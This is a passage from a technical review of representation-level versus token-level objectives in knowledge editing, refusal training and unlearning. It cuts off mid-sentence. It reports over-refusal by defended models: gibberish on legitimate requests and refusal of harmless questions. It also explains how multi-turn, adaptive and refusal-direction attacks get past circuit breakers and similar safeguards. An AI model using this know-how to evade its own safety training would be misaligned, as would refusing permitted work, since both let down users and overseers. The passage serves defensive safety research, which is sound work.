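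SAKE runs the unedited model on each prompt and records the last-layer activation at the last token, where the model is about to write the old answer. It then puts an instruction before the prompt, telling the model not to mention Ankara and to repeat the sentence with "Glasgow", and records the activation again. This gives two sets of activations, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$. The edit is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from the first set to the second:

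$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s.$$

The formula comes from optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. The mapped activations have the same mean and covariance as the target set. In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose a number in the activation averages 2 for the old answer, with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 for the new answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Then $A = 0.5$ and $b = 4$, so a paraphrase at 0 moves to 4 and one at 4 moves to 6. A constant vector would add the difference in means, 3, and move them to 3 and 7. If the model writes "Glasgow" only above 3.5, the map works on both paraphrases, but the constant vector fails on the first.

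For each new prompt, a scope detector measures how far the prompt's embedding (a vector representing the whole prompt) is from the average embedding of the training prompts. If the distance is below a threshold, SAKE replaces the last activation $h$ with $m(h)$; otherwise it leaves $h$ unchanged. A higher threshold applies the edit to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated prompts.

The target is representation-level because no step uses gradient descent to raise the probability of "Glasgow". Still, like any last-layer target, it is close to a token-level one. The target activations come from a model that is about to repeat a word it was prompted to repeat, so they need not contain any information about the university.

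### Doubts and paraphrases

Scialanga and colleagues tested the first 150 CounterFact edits with two kinds of doubting prompt. The first contains the new answer, an objection that it can't be right and a request for the correct one. The second contains an insistent claim that the old answer is right and a made-up reply agreeing and apologising. The table shows how often the model still gave the new answer.

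| Method | GPT2-XL, objection | GPT2-XL, old answer asserted | Llama 2 7B, objection | Llama 2 7B, old answer asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 4.00% | 3.33% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| ROME | 33.33% | 14.00% | 1.33% | 23.33% |
| Simple steering (ActAdd) | 82.00% | 80.67% | 82.67% | 98.00% |
| SAKE | 98.67% | 98.67% | 92.00% | 98.67% |

The ActAdd baseline uses one pair of prompts per edit and SAKE's scope detector, and it achieves about three quarters or more of SAKE's lead over ROME. So varied prompts aren't the main reason for the lead on this test. The target, the detector and the run-time change could each explain it. ROME changes what the model computes at the university's name, and the user's later text can outweigh that change. Steering acts after the model has read the doubting text.

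The test also can't distinguish a model that has integrated the new fact well from one that writes "Glasgow" whenever the detector fires. The "is not" prompts described earlier could help distinguish them, but Scialanga and colleagues did not use them.

On 2,000 CounterFact edits, they measured how often the model gave the new answer to the edit prompt and to paraphrases.

| Method | GPT2-XL, edit prompt | GPT2-XL, paraphrases | Llama 2 7B, edit prompt | Llama 2 7B, paraphrases |
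|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.55% | 73.70% | 99.95% | 68.20% |
| ActAdd, one pair of prompts | 85.00% | 29.78% | 90.10% | 33.65% |
| Difference in means over many prompts | 85.05% | 35.45% | 91.05% | 40.73% |
| SAKE | 97.00% | 84.85% | 97.70% | 82.03% |

The third row is an ablation that uses SAKE's prompts and detector but adds the constant vector $\mu_t - \mu_s$. Averaging over many prompts improved the paraphrase score by only about 6 or 7 percentage points over a single pair, while letting the shift depend on the activation improved it by more than 40. This counts against the idea that activation targets are robust because averaging removes the effect of wording. The constant vector also did far worse than ROME, whose target is a word. A constant vector seems too simple here, as it did in the conversion of fine-tuning into steering.

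SAKE needs varied prompts to fit its map, though about 50 paraphrases were enough to reach 92% on the edit prompt and 84% on paraphrases. Its specificity was slightly better than ROME's in GPT2-XL (84.52% vs. 82.67%) but worse in Llama 2 (85.59% vs. 93.48%).

### Steering more than the last layer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026, *The Anatomy of an Edit*) chose where to steer by studying edited models. For each attention and MLP block, they measured how much adding its output to the residual stream changed the log-probability of the old and new answers. They compared these contributions before and after editing with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT. When edits worked, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, and attention and MLP blocks both helped suppress the old one.

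Their method, MEGA, fits the same kind of map as SAKE and uses the same scope detector, but it steers many layers, such as layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL's 48. It changes the residual stream just after the attention output is added to it, and first reduces the activations to 512 principal components to make the map more stable.

Cao and colleagues reran the main methods on 120 CounterFact edits. MEGA gave the new answer to 93% of paraphrases in GPT2-XL and 91% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 85% and 83% for SAKE. On the doubt tests, MEGA scored between 97% and 100%. But SAKE's advantage over weight editing on paraphrases nearly disappeared in Llama 2, where ROME scored 81% and MEMIT 83%. MEMIT had scored 55.13% in the SAKE experiments, which made all 2,000 edits at once instead of resetting the model after each one.

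Steering a single middle layer worked much less well than steering the last layer. In GPT2-XL, it succeeded on 2.5% of edit prompts at layer 20, 17.5% at layer 25 and 63.3% at layer 30, while SAKE reached 99% at the last layer. This is probably because attention brings the old answer to the last token in the middle and late layers, where it can overwrite an earlier change. But single-layer edits therefore worked best close to the output, where a target on activations differs least from a target on word scores.

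### What follows from the new fact

The Popular dataset contains 885 edits about well-known subjects and tests whether the edited model also gets the consequences right. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should give that sibling's profession when asked for the profession of "Prince's sibling". It should also name the new sibling when a prompt refers to Prince as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or uses another form of his name. Other facts, such as his mother's name, should stay the same.

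Scialanga and colleagues reported that SAKE beat ROME on all four kinds of question in both models. On questions about the new sibling, for example, SAKE scored 50.00% in GPT2-XL, compared with 38.62% for ROME. Because SAKE trains on implications as well as paraphrases, the researchers built a control called CompMEMIT, which gives MEMIT the edit prompt and ten of SAKE's implication prompts as simultaneous edits. CompMEMIT did worse than ROME on every measure except Llama 2's score for leaving other facts about the subject unchanged, where CompMEMIT scored 48.83% and ROME scored 29.90%.

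They conclude that training on several implications for the same subject harms the model, but the failure may be specific to MEMIT. MEMIT's key depends on the subject's name, so prompts about Prince's sibling and about the sibling's profession have nearly the same key but need different values. The least-squares solution approximates the average of those values, which may produce neither answer. A fairer control would search for one value that works for all the prompts. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they added other facts about the subject to MEMIT's search, and this reduced overfitting. CompMEMIT therefore doesn't show that varied prompts are useless with a token-level target.

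*Believe It or Not* (2025) studied facts that models learn through ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It found that the documents implanted a false fact much better when they were consistent with each other and stated the fact directly, while realism mattered much less. Better training text can therefore strengthen an edit without any activation target.

The original SAKE results for Popular also don't include how often the edits themselves worked, but Cao and colleagues reported this in their rerun on 120 Popular edits.

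| Question | GPT2-XL: ROME | SAKE | MEGA | Llama 2 7B: ROME | SAKE | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 45% | 80% | 99% | 47% | 82% |
| A fact about the new answer | 22% | 60% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| The subject described indirectly | 0% | 35% | 45% | 4% | 24% | 25% |
| Another name for the subject | 53% | 70% | 64% | 73% | 63% | 64% |
| Another fact about the subject | 27% | 38% | 32% | 53% | 48% | 33% |

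SAKE failed on more than half of the edits, and ROME had the best average over the five measures in Llama 2. Steering's most consistent advantage is on indirect descriptions. For an edit about Prince, for example, ROME's key comes from his name, which doesn't appear in "the founder of Paisley Park Records". SAKE and MEGA act at the end of the prompt, so they can work whenever the detector recognises the prompt. This advantage probably comes from where the edit acts.

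The other scores may cover different sets of edits for each method. A variant of MEGA that steered only MLP outputs got 1.7% of the edited facts right but scored 100% on alternative names. This suggests that the other scores include only some edits, perhaps the successful ones. If so, SAKE's 60% in GPT2-XL may apply to fewer than half of the edits.

With Llama 2, SAKE's score for facts about the new answer also fell from 44.32% in the original study to 13% in the rerun. The rerun used different test cases and paraphrases. It seems to have used 10 implication prompts per edit, while the original used about 50 for Llama 2, so the score may depend heavily on the number of these prompts.

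### Learning from a model that has the fact in context

Learn the Inference, from Zhang and colleagues, avoids some of these confounds because it keeps the edit in the weights and needs no detector. It changes only the search for ROME's new value $m$ and then writes $m$ into the same matrix with the same formula. The teacher is the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt, as in "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the edit prompt. The search minimises

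$$\lambda L_{\text{subject}} + \beta L_{\text{output}} + \alpha L_{\text{word}}.$$

The first term aligns the edited model's state at the subject's last token with the teacher's, at a layer after the edit (layer 15 in GPT-J). The second aligns the two models' output probabilities after the prompt, and the third is ROME's usual loss on the new answer. Only the first is a representation-level objective, since the other two concern the output.

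On the multi-hop questions described earlier, where the edited answer is wrong, the method made that answer much less likely.

| Model | Edited answer, ROME | With Learn the Inference | Correct answer, ROME | With Learn the Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 41.03% | 11.12% | 17.96% | 17.17% |
| GPT-2 XL | 23.32% | 10.08% | 11.76% | 11.03% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.66% | 15.55% | 24.98% | 23.48% |

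The correct answer became slightly less likely in all three models. The edited models repeat "Steve Jobs" less often, but there is no sign that they reason better with the new fact. Paraphrase scores fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. On questions about another property of the same subject, the average probability of the edited answer in GPT-J fell from 54.15% to 10.18%. The probability of the correct answer rose only from 1.80% to 3.52%, still about half its value before the edit.

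When Zhang and colleagues removed only the output term, the method did about as well as plain ROME. When they removed only the subject term, it still improved on ROME, though less than with both terms. So the activation target helps only alongside a target on the teacher's full output probabilities. They suggest that without the output term, the word loss overwhelms the constraint on the subject's state.

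Another possible explanation is that the teacher's state at the subject does not contain the new fact. In an appendix to *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) gave two small Qwen models prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and copied activations into a run where the name was Rocky. Copying the state at "dog" in the question had no effect on the answer, while copying the state at the name itself switched it completely. The models retrieved the name from where the prompt stated it. If GPT-J does the same with "Steve Jobs", matching its state at the second "Microsoft" would give the edited model little information about the new fact. Jumle's test covered only seven facts and used different models, so this explanation is tentative.

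### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from single edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J or Llama 2, all old and fairly small models. Newer work mostly combines activation changes with token-level targets. For example, *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced overfitting in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a vector computed partly from 512 pairs of prompts, but it trained the vector with a loss on the new answer and applied it only when a classifier fired.

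RILKE gives clearer evidence that run-time edits can be robust without an activation target. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small module for each fact that uses the current activation to compute a shift. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the answer, plus a term that penalises changes in the output probabilities when random noise is added to the activation. A router activates the module whose training query is most similar to the new query, provided their cosine similarity is above 0.9.

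The RILKE paper tests 1,000 edits with long, free-form answers, measuring word overlap with the reference answers on paraphrased questions. RILKE scored 0.882 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.623 for the next-best method, and 0.718 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.401. Its router sent over 93% of paraphrases to the right module and ignored over 98% of unrelated queries. Removing the noise term lowered a similarity score on paraphrases in Llama only from 0.963 to 0.909, so most of the robustness came from the rest of the design. With an input-dependent shift and a good router, an ordinary loss on the output words was enough to make the edits robust.

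The objective for a weight edit can also include a term for activations. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that MEMIT's success rate fell from 90.9% to 72.7% when the preceding sentence contained a rare word related to the old answer. Their method, CoRE, searches for the new value using prefixes built from the subject and both answers, and penalises differences between the model's hidden states under different prefixes. The penalty pushes these states to agree but doesn't specify what they should be. CoRE narrowed the gap considerably, but its prefixes are much more distracting than MEMIT's, so the penalty may explain only part of the improvement. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) addresses a similar problem with an output target, training the model to make the same predictions from the last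 few tokens as from the full text.

Constant vectors have performed poorly in tests on newer models. In his main experiment, Jumle stored statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper" as activation shifts in Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, then added them back at three late layers in later conversations. At most 15% of replies used the fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strengths, the models mostly repeated a word from the fact, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The shifts never improved accuracy on yes/no questions about the facts. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to those without the memory, so the gate did not cause these failures.

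Jumle's explanation is that attention computes a fact's meaning anew for each question, while a stored vector is an average over earlier questions. For a fact, that average mainly preserves the word to output. This fits SAKE's ablation, in which a constant vector did well on the edit prompt, where that word comes next, but badly on paraphrases. Jumle didn't test a map like SAKE's, so his results don't rule out that an input-dependent shift could work.

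Steering can also leave the fact in the prompt and control whether the model follows it. Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TASK Memory* on five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. When a model had an outdated answer in its weights, it gave that answer in 4.9% to 46.3% of cases despite a correct note in the prompt. Their system steers the model towards the note when a question is about the same subject and away from it otherwise, and reduced these errors to 1.5% or less in every model and dataset. Without the note, the steered model answered only 1.7% of CounterFact questions correctly, the same as the unmodified model, though Zhao and colleagues had not trained the steering vectors to carry facts. The system also includes a weight edit in the style of ROME, which raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 7.5 percentage points but made little difference to single facts.

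## Do representation-level objectives make refusal harder to undo?

In tests from 2024, training objectives that act on activations made refusal much harder to get around than ordinary refusal training did. Attacks succeeded far more often in later tests, which used longer conversations or attackers who adapted to the defence. Several of these methods also disturb the model's activations during training but keep a token-level loss, which measures how likely the model is to write a refusal.

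| Method | What the loss measures | What training does to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Activations | Turns harmful ones away from their original direction |
| Representation bending | Mainly activations | Widens the gap between safe and unsafe ones |
| Latent adversarial training | Words of the reply | Shifts them towards a harmful reply |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Words of the reply | Suppresses the refusal vector on harmful prompts |
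| DeepRefusal | Words of the reply | Suppresses the refusal vector at random layers and tokens |

### Blocking the states behind a harmful answer

Circuit breakers try to stop a model from passing through the internal states that lead to harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used Representation Rerouting for this, the method that served as the first example of a representation-level objective above. Let $h$ be the original model's activation and $h'$ the activation of the model in training. The losses on harmful and harmless text are

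$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max(0, \cos(h', h)), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h' - h\rVert_2.$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}},$$

so training starts by disrupting harmful states and gives both terms equal weight by the end.

Suppose the original activation on a piece of harmful text is $(3, 4)$. If training moves it to $(5, 0)$, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and so is the loss. At $(4, -3)$, the two activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero at $(40, -30)$, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, and Zou and colleagues found that activations often did become much longer. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original one. The loss is zero in all of them, whether or not they lead to a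 refusal, which is probably why models trained this way often produce gibberish instead of refusing.

For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the answers, so the model learns to react to what it is writing regardless of the prompt. The loss applies at every token of the answer. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations, borderline requests from XSTest and, for Llama, examples of refusals.

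The table gives their results. The average covers nine kinds of attack on HarmBench requests, plus the same requests without any attack. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10, and WildChat is a collection of real user conversations.

| Model | Average attack success | Success with a harmful opening supplied | MT-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
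| With adversarial training | 31.7% | 46.9% | 6.00 | – |
| With circuit breakers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | 84.9% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

Adversarial training, which here means training on automatically generated attacks, reduced Mistral's conversation quality far more than circuit breakers did. Over-refusal in Llama nearly tripled with circuit breakers, though from a low level.

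The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the original models had ordinary refusal training but no further training on the circuit-breaker examples. The choice of examples strongly affected the results. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category, and it carried over to other categories better from broad ones such as illegal activities than from narrow ones such as cybercrime.

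Some of the benefit may also come from checking every token of the answer. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original model's activations and replaced the answer with a refusal if the classifier flagged any token. On five of the tests, attacks on Llama succeeded on average 32.6% of the time against the original model, 6.8% with this classifier, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The classifier therefore achieved most of the improvement without changing the activations. However, the attacks in this comparison were not designed to fool the classifier.

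*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) uses distance instead of angle. If $s$ is safe text and $u$ is unsafe text, the main part of its loss has the form

$$\lVert h'(s)-h(s)\rVert_2 - \alpha\,\lVert h'(u)-h(u)\rVert_2,$$

which keeps safe activations in place and pushes unsafe ones away. Distance has no natural stopping point, whereas the circuit-breaker loss reaches zero at a right angle. It also rewards changes that may have little effect. Moving $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ gives a distance of 5 but leaves the direction unchanged, and later blocks rescale their inputs before using them. The objective therefore has a further part that encourages consistent refusals instead of random output, which circuit breakers lack.

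### Practising refusal under disturbed activations

A model that already refuses a harmful request learns little from another example of refusing it, because the gradient term $1-p$ is small when the probability $p$ of the refusal is high. Disturbing the activations until the refusal becomes unlikely makes this term large. The model then has to learn to produce the same refusal from a state in which it would otherwise comply.

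Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for such states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give each harmful request a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$. An inner search finds the small disturbance $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, and training then makes the refusal likely under that disturbance:

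$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\tilde y \mid h+\delta), \qquad \min_\theta L(y \mid h+\delta^*).$$

Both losses are computed on words. The disturbance is present only during training, and it affects only the prompt's token positions, at four layers spread through the model.

Suppose a model refuses when a single number in its activation is above 2, and a harmful prompt gives it a value of 3. A disturbance of up to 2 can lower the value to 1, so the model complies. Training can fix this by raising the value for harmful prompts above 4, or by lowering the threshold below 1. Lowering the threshold might also make the model refuse harmless prompts, so the researchers train on ordinary conversations too.

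Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with refusal training that makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely. Averaged over six tests, attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 19.6% of the time before further training, 6.0% after refusal training and 1.8% after the full method. The full method also perturbed the model's input vectors, so latent adversarial training may not account for the whole drop from 6.0% to 1.8%. The full method used nine times as much computation as refusal training and reduced accuracy on MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

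Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with a fixed disturbance. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four quite different kinds of attack all moved activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal vector. When they restored the component along that vector to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks mostly stopped working. If attacks share this effect, training can imitate them without generating attack text.

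The ideal objective would find the worst disturbance for every prompt:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid h+\delta)}{p_\theta(\text{compliance}\mid h+\delta)}\Big].$$

ReFAT approximates the inner minimum by setting the refusal component of harmful prompts to its average for harmless ones, then trains the model to write a refusal anyway. It recomputes the refusal vector for each batch from a random sample of harmful and harmless prompts. Since this vector partly captures harmfulness, the method trains the model to recognise harm from the remaining signals. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT reduced the success of various attacks on three models with much less computation than earlier adversarial training, while preserving general abilities.

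### Comparing the methods on the same model

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combine this kind of suppression with a token-level repair from the earlier section, training on refusals that follow a harmful start. Their method, DeepRefusal, minimises

$$-0.2\,\log p(y \mid x, y'_{\le k};\, \tilde h) \;-\; 0.8\,\log p(y \mid x;\, \tilde h),$$

where $y$ is the desired reply to the prompt $x$ and $\tilde h$ stands for activations with the refusal direction partly suppressed. The first term uses harmful prompts and follows the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, $y'_{\le k}$, with a refusal. The second covers ordinary refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. A random draw with probability $p$ selects layers, and another selects token positions, so with $p = 0.5$ the suppression affects a quarter of all combinations.

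Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data without the suppression. The first four result columns show the share of attacks that succeeded. Where they tested two versions of the refusal direction, the table shows results for the more damaging one.

| Extra training | Requests disguised as code | Automatically optimised text | Harmful opening supplied | Refusal direction suppressed | GSM8K |
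|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary refusals | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 72.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| LAT | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 72.4% |

DeepRefusal's near-zero score with the refusal direction suppressed is the least surprising result, because its training suppressed the same direction. The requests disguised as code are a better test of whether the training carries over, and no other method came close to DeepRefusal on them. Training took only about 45 minutes on one GPU.

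The very low GSM8K score for circuit breakers is probably a mistake. Xie and colleagues attribute it to gibberish, but their paper lists the same MMLU and GSM8K scores, 58.82 and 42.84, for the circuit-breaker versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. These are close to the original Mistral's scores and far from the original Llama's, so someone may have copied them from the Mistral row into the Llama row. The Llama scores also don't fit Zou and colleagues' finding that the Llama model's average on a group of benchmarks that includes GSM8K fell by only half a percentage point.

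As a side effect, DeepRefusal lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, the largest drop of any method tested on that model. In Mistral-7B, 73.5% of the requests disguised as code still succeeded after DeepRefusal training, compared with 15.4% for circuit breakers. So a method with an activation loss did much better in one model and much worse in another on the same kind of attack.

A separate experiment varies the suppression probability $p$ in Llama while keeping the data and target words the same. When $p = 0$, the method is ordinary token-level training on refusals that follow a harmful start.

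| Suppression probability | Requests disguised as code | Automatically optimised text | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

This is the best-controlled evidence here that acting on activations strengthens refusal. Suppressing the direction made a very large difference without any activation target. At high probabilities, the model evidently refuses too readily, but at 0.5 it still refused fewer harmless prompts than the model trained on ordinary refusals, which refused 39.5%.

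The suppression still needed better training data alongside it. When Xie and colleagues left out the training examples of refusing after a harmful start, the success rate of attacks with a harmful opening rose from 0.4% to 83.7%. These token-level examples seem to fix failures that occur partway through an answer, while the suppression protects against prompts that hide their harmfulness.

Keeping the original refusal direction also worked better than recomputing it during training, as ReFAT does. With recomputed directions, attacks that suppressed refusal succeeded about three quarters of the time. Xie and colleagues found that these directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. HARC blends old and new directions, which may avoid some of this instability. The variant with recomputed directions was a modified DeepRefusal, not a full reproduction of ReFAT, so its results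 don't show how well ReFAT itself would have done.

Attackers, like defenders, can target either a model's output or its internal states. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models often reverted to refusing after malicious edits aimed at a reply's opening words, while edits aimed at internal states had more lasting effects.

### Longer conversations

Zou and colleagues limited their claim about circuit breakers to conversations with a single request and reply. A few months later, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against experienced human attackers in longer conversations. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. The comparison includes DeRTa, which uses a token loss to train models to refuse at later points in a reply. All three defences in the table use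 Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the automated column, a request counts as successful if any of six single-turn attacks worked.

| Defence | Loss on | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Activations | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Words, under disturbed activations | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | Words | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The defences ranked in the same order with human testers, but DeRTa came closer to the other two. Attacks on DeRTa succeeded about eight times as often as attacks on circuit breakers in the automated tests, but only 1.7 times as often with human testers. LAT nearly matched circuit breakers in the automated tests but was almost 24 percentage points worse with human testers. Zou and colleagues' Cygnet model, which combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, withstood nearly all of their automated attacks, but human testers succeeded against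 it 70.4% of the time. Different people tested different defences, so small differences in success rates may not mean much.

Successful attempts took the testers an average of 13.9 minutes with circuit breakers, 17.3 with LAT and 12.6 with DeRTa. These averages leave out failed attempts, but they don't suggest that circuit breakers made successful ones much slower.

The testers also noticed over-refusal that the benchmarks had largely missed. They reported that circuit breakers could turn a conversation into gibberish once certain words came up, even when the request was legitimate, and that the conversation did not recover. Models trained with LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after they had already refused something. One tester described all of the defended models as "TOO safe" to want to use. The testers spent most of their time making harmful requests, so we can't infer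 from their comments how often ordinary users would have these problems.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the model's activations to find out why longer conversations get past circuit breakers in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. In their initial automated multi-turn tests on ten harmful goals, 54.2% of the attempts succeeded, only slightly less than for the original Llama model. The automated scoring didn't always match their definition of success, so they verified five successful conversations by hand and studied those in detail.

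They trained a classifier on the circuit-breaker model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless answers in single-turn conversations. It was right on 99.9% of new single-turn examples. They then gave the model the final harmful reply from each longer conversation, along with different amounts of the text before it. The classifier usually labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was included, even though the reply was the same.

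Circuit breakers can only block harmful states that resemble those in the training data. If the earlier conversation makes the model's activations during a harmful reply resemble those for harmless text, the rerouting loss has not trained the model to interrupt it. The other half of the objective may even help produce the reply, because it trains the model to leave harmless-looking states unchanged. Even with an activation target at every token of an answer, the defense still depends on the prompt, because attention brings the earlier text into those activations. Training on harmful answers at the end of long conversations would be an obvious remedy to try.

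More recent results for circuit breakers show lower multi-turn attack success rates, but these are still well above the single-turn figures. In *D-Judge* (2026), five kinds of multi-turn attack on HarmBench requests succeeded an average of 17.0% of the time against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 (range 12.9% to 23.4%). The paper's own defence, which rewrites the model's replies without changing their meaning, reduced the average to 10.7% by itself and to 3.0% when combined with circuit breakers. Averages range from 17% to 54% across studies, probably because the studies used different requests, attack settings and scoring.

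Steering towards refusal while the model runs has a similar weakness. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a difference-in-means refusal vector worked reasonably well against repeated single-turn attacks but not in multi-turn conversations. The paper's own adapters also use directions in weight or activation space, and the two main versions improved defence in multi-turn tests by about 15 and 30 percentage points over the undefended model. The refusal vector's poor multi-turn results may therefore be due more to that particular direction than to the use of activations.

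### Attackers who know the defence

Fixed tests can overstate robustness because attackers can adapt to a defence. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker alters the model's input vectors directly. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama. After three small changes to the test, both rates rose to 100%. Both papers describe this kind of test as unrealistically strong for many purposes. The attacker needs the model's weights, so the attack matters mostly for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

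Text-only attacks can achieve the same result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences using attacks adapted to each one and large amounts of computation. Circuit breakers failed in 100% of cases on HarmBench. Most of the other defences failed more than 90% of the time, including some that used only prompts, filters or training on words, so the weakness is not specific to defences that target activations.

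Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the failure to harmful answers that can produce activations unlike those in training. This seems to fit better than the explanation from Nasr and colleagues, who compare circuit breakers to defences that train on known attacks and can't cope with new ones, because circuit breakers train on harmful answers rather than attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a similar result for detectors that read activations. Attackers who could optimise against such a detector produced harmful text while keeping the activations close to harmless ones, even when the detector used thousands of dimensions.

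A 100% success rate in such tests means that a determined attacker with enough resources can get through. The defence can still stop less determined attackers, and results from human testers suggest that circuit breakers do stop some of them. DeepRefusal's figures come from a fixed set of attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the adaptive results for circuit breakers. Xie and colleagues also excluded attacks that fine-tune the model, so their low success rates don't measure resistance to relearning.

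*Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses the activation-based circuit-breaker loss but warns that training can satisfy it by shifting or disguising the model's harmful activations while barely reducing the probability of the harmful words. The paper therefore adds a token-level constraint that requires the probability of the harmful reply to fall below a threshold.

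## Do representation-level objectives remove knowledge or only hide it?

Representation-level objectives mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it, as do most token-level objectives. Unlearning edits a model to remove knowledge or an ability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. After the edit, the model usually fails questions on the topic. But a little further training often brings the right answers back, much faster than a model without the knowledge could learn them. Researchers measure this relearning to find out how much knowledge remains in the weights.

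The editor supplies a forget set of text on the unwanted topic and a retain set of text the model should handle as before. Most of the experiments below use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

### Lowering probabilities or scrambling activations

The simplest output-level method, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its cross-entropy loss on the forget set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Since the pull on a token's score has size $1-p$, gradient ascent pulls harder as the token becomes less likely, and nothing tells it to stop. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to a text, the loss is

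$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\Big).$$

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\log(\pi'/\pi))$, where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to the text. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to 0.24 when the text's log-probability has fallen by 20, and to 0.01 when it has fallen by 50.

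Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets its target at a middle layer instead. With $h$ and $h'$ for the original and edited activations, it minimises

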